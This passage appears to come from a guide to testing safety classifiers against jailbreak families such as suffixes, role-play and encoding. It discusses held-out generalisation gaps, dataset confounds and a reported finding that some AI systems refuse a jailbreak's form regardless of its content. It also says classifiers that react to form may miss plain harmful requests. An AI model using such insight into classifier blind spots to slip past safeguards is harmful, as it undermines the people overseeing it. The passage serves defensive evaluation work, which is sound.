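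Uneven gaps, like those in the worked example, are harder to attribute to general overfitting. The classifier seems to have learned something that carries over to suffixes and role-play but not to encoding. It may rely on recognisable words, which encoding removes, or suffixes and role-play may have had close relatives in training while encoding had none. Holding out the relatives as well would help separate these explanations. If the gap for role-play then grew from 6 points to 60, the classifier would be no better at unfamiliar methods in general than it was at encoding.

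Uneven results across families may also come from differences in the source data. Fomin's results often varied more between datasets of the same attack type than between attack types. If each family in a test comes from a single dataset, the differences between families may reflect how those datasets were formatted or labelled. To check this, the tester would need at least two sources per family, or a collection in which only the attack method changes.

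Occasionally a gap is negative, meaning the classifier catches more of a family without training on it. Small negative gaps are probably noise from training. A large one that recurs over several seeds suggests that the family's training examples are mislabelled or misleading.

Attack wrappers can also make detection easier, even when the classifier doesn't recognize the request inside. Maple and colleagues found that three of the eight AI systems they tested gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the same requests asked plainly. They suggest that some systems may refuse the form of a jailbreak regardless of its content. The systems may also have misunderstood the disguised requests, or the automated graders may have made mistakes. A safety classifier that reacts to form could have small or even negative gaps on elaborate attacks and still miss the plain request. The tester can check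 for this by scoring each harmful request without its wrapper, and a harmless request inside the same wrapper.
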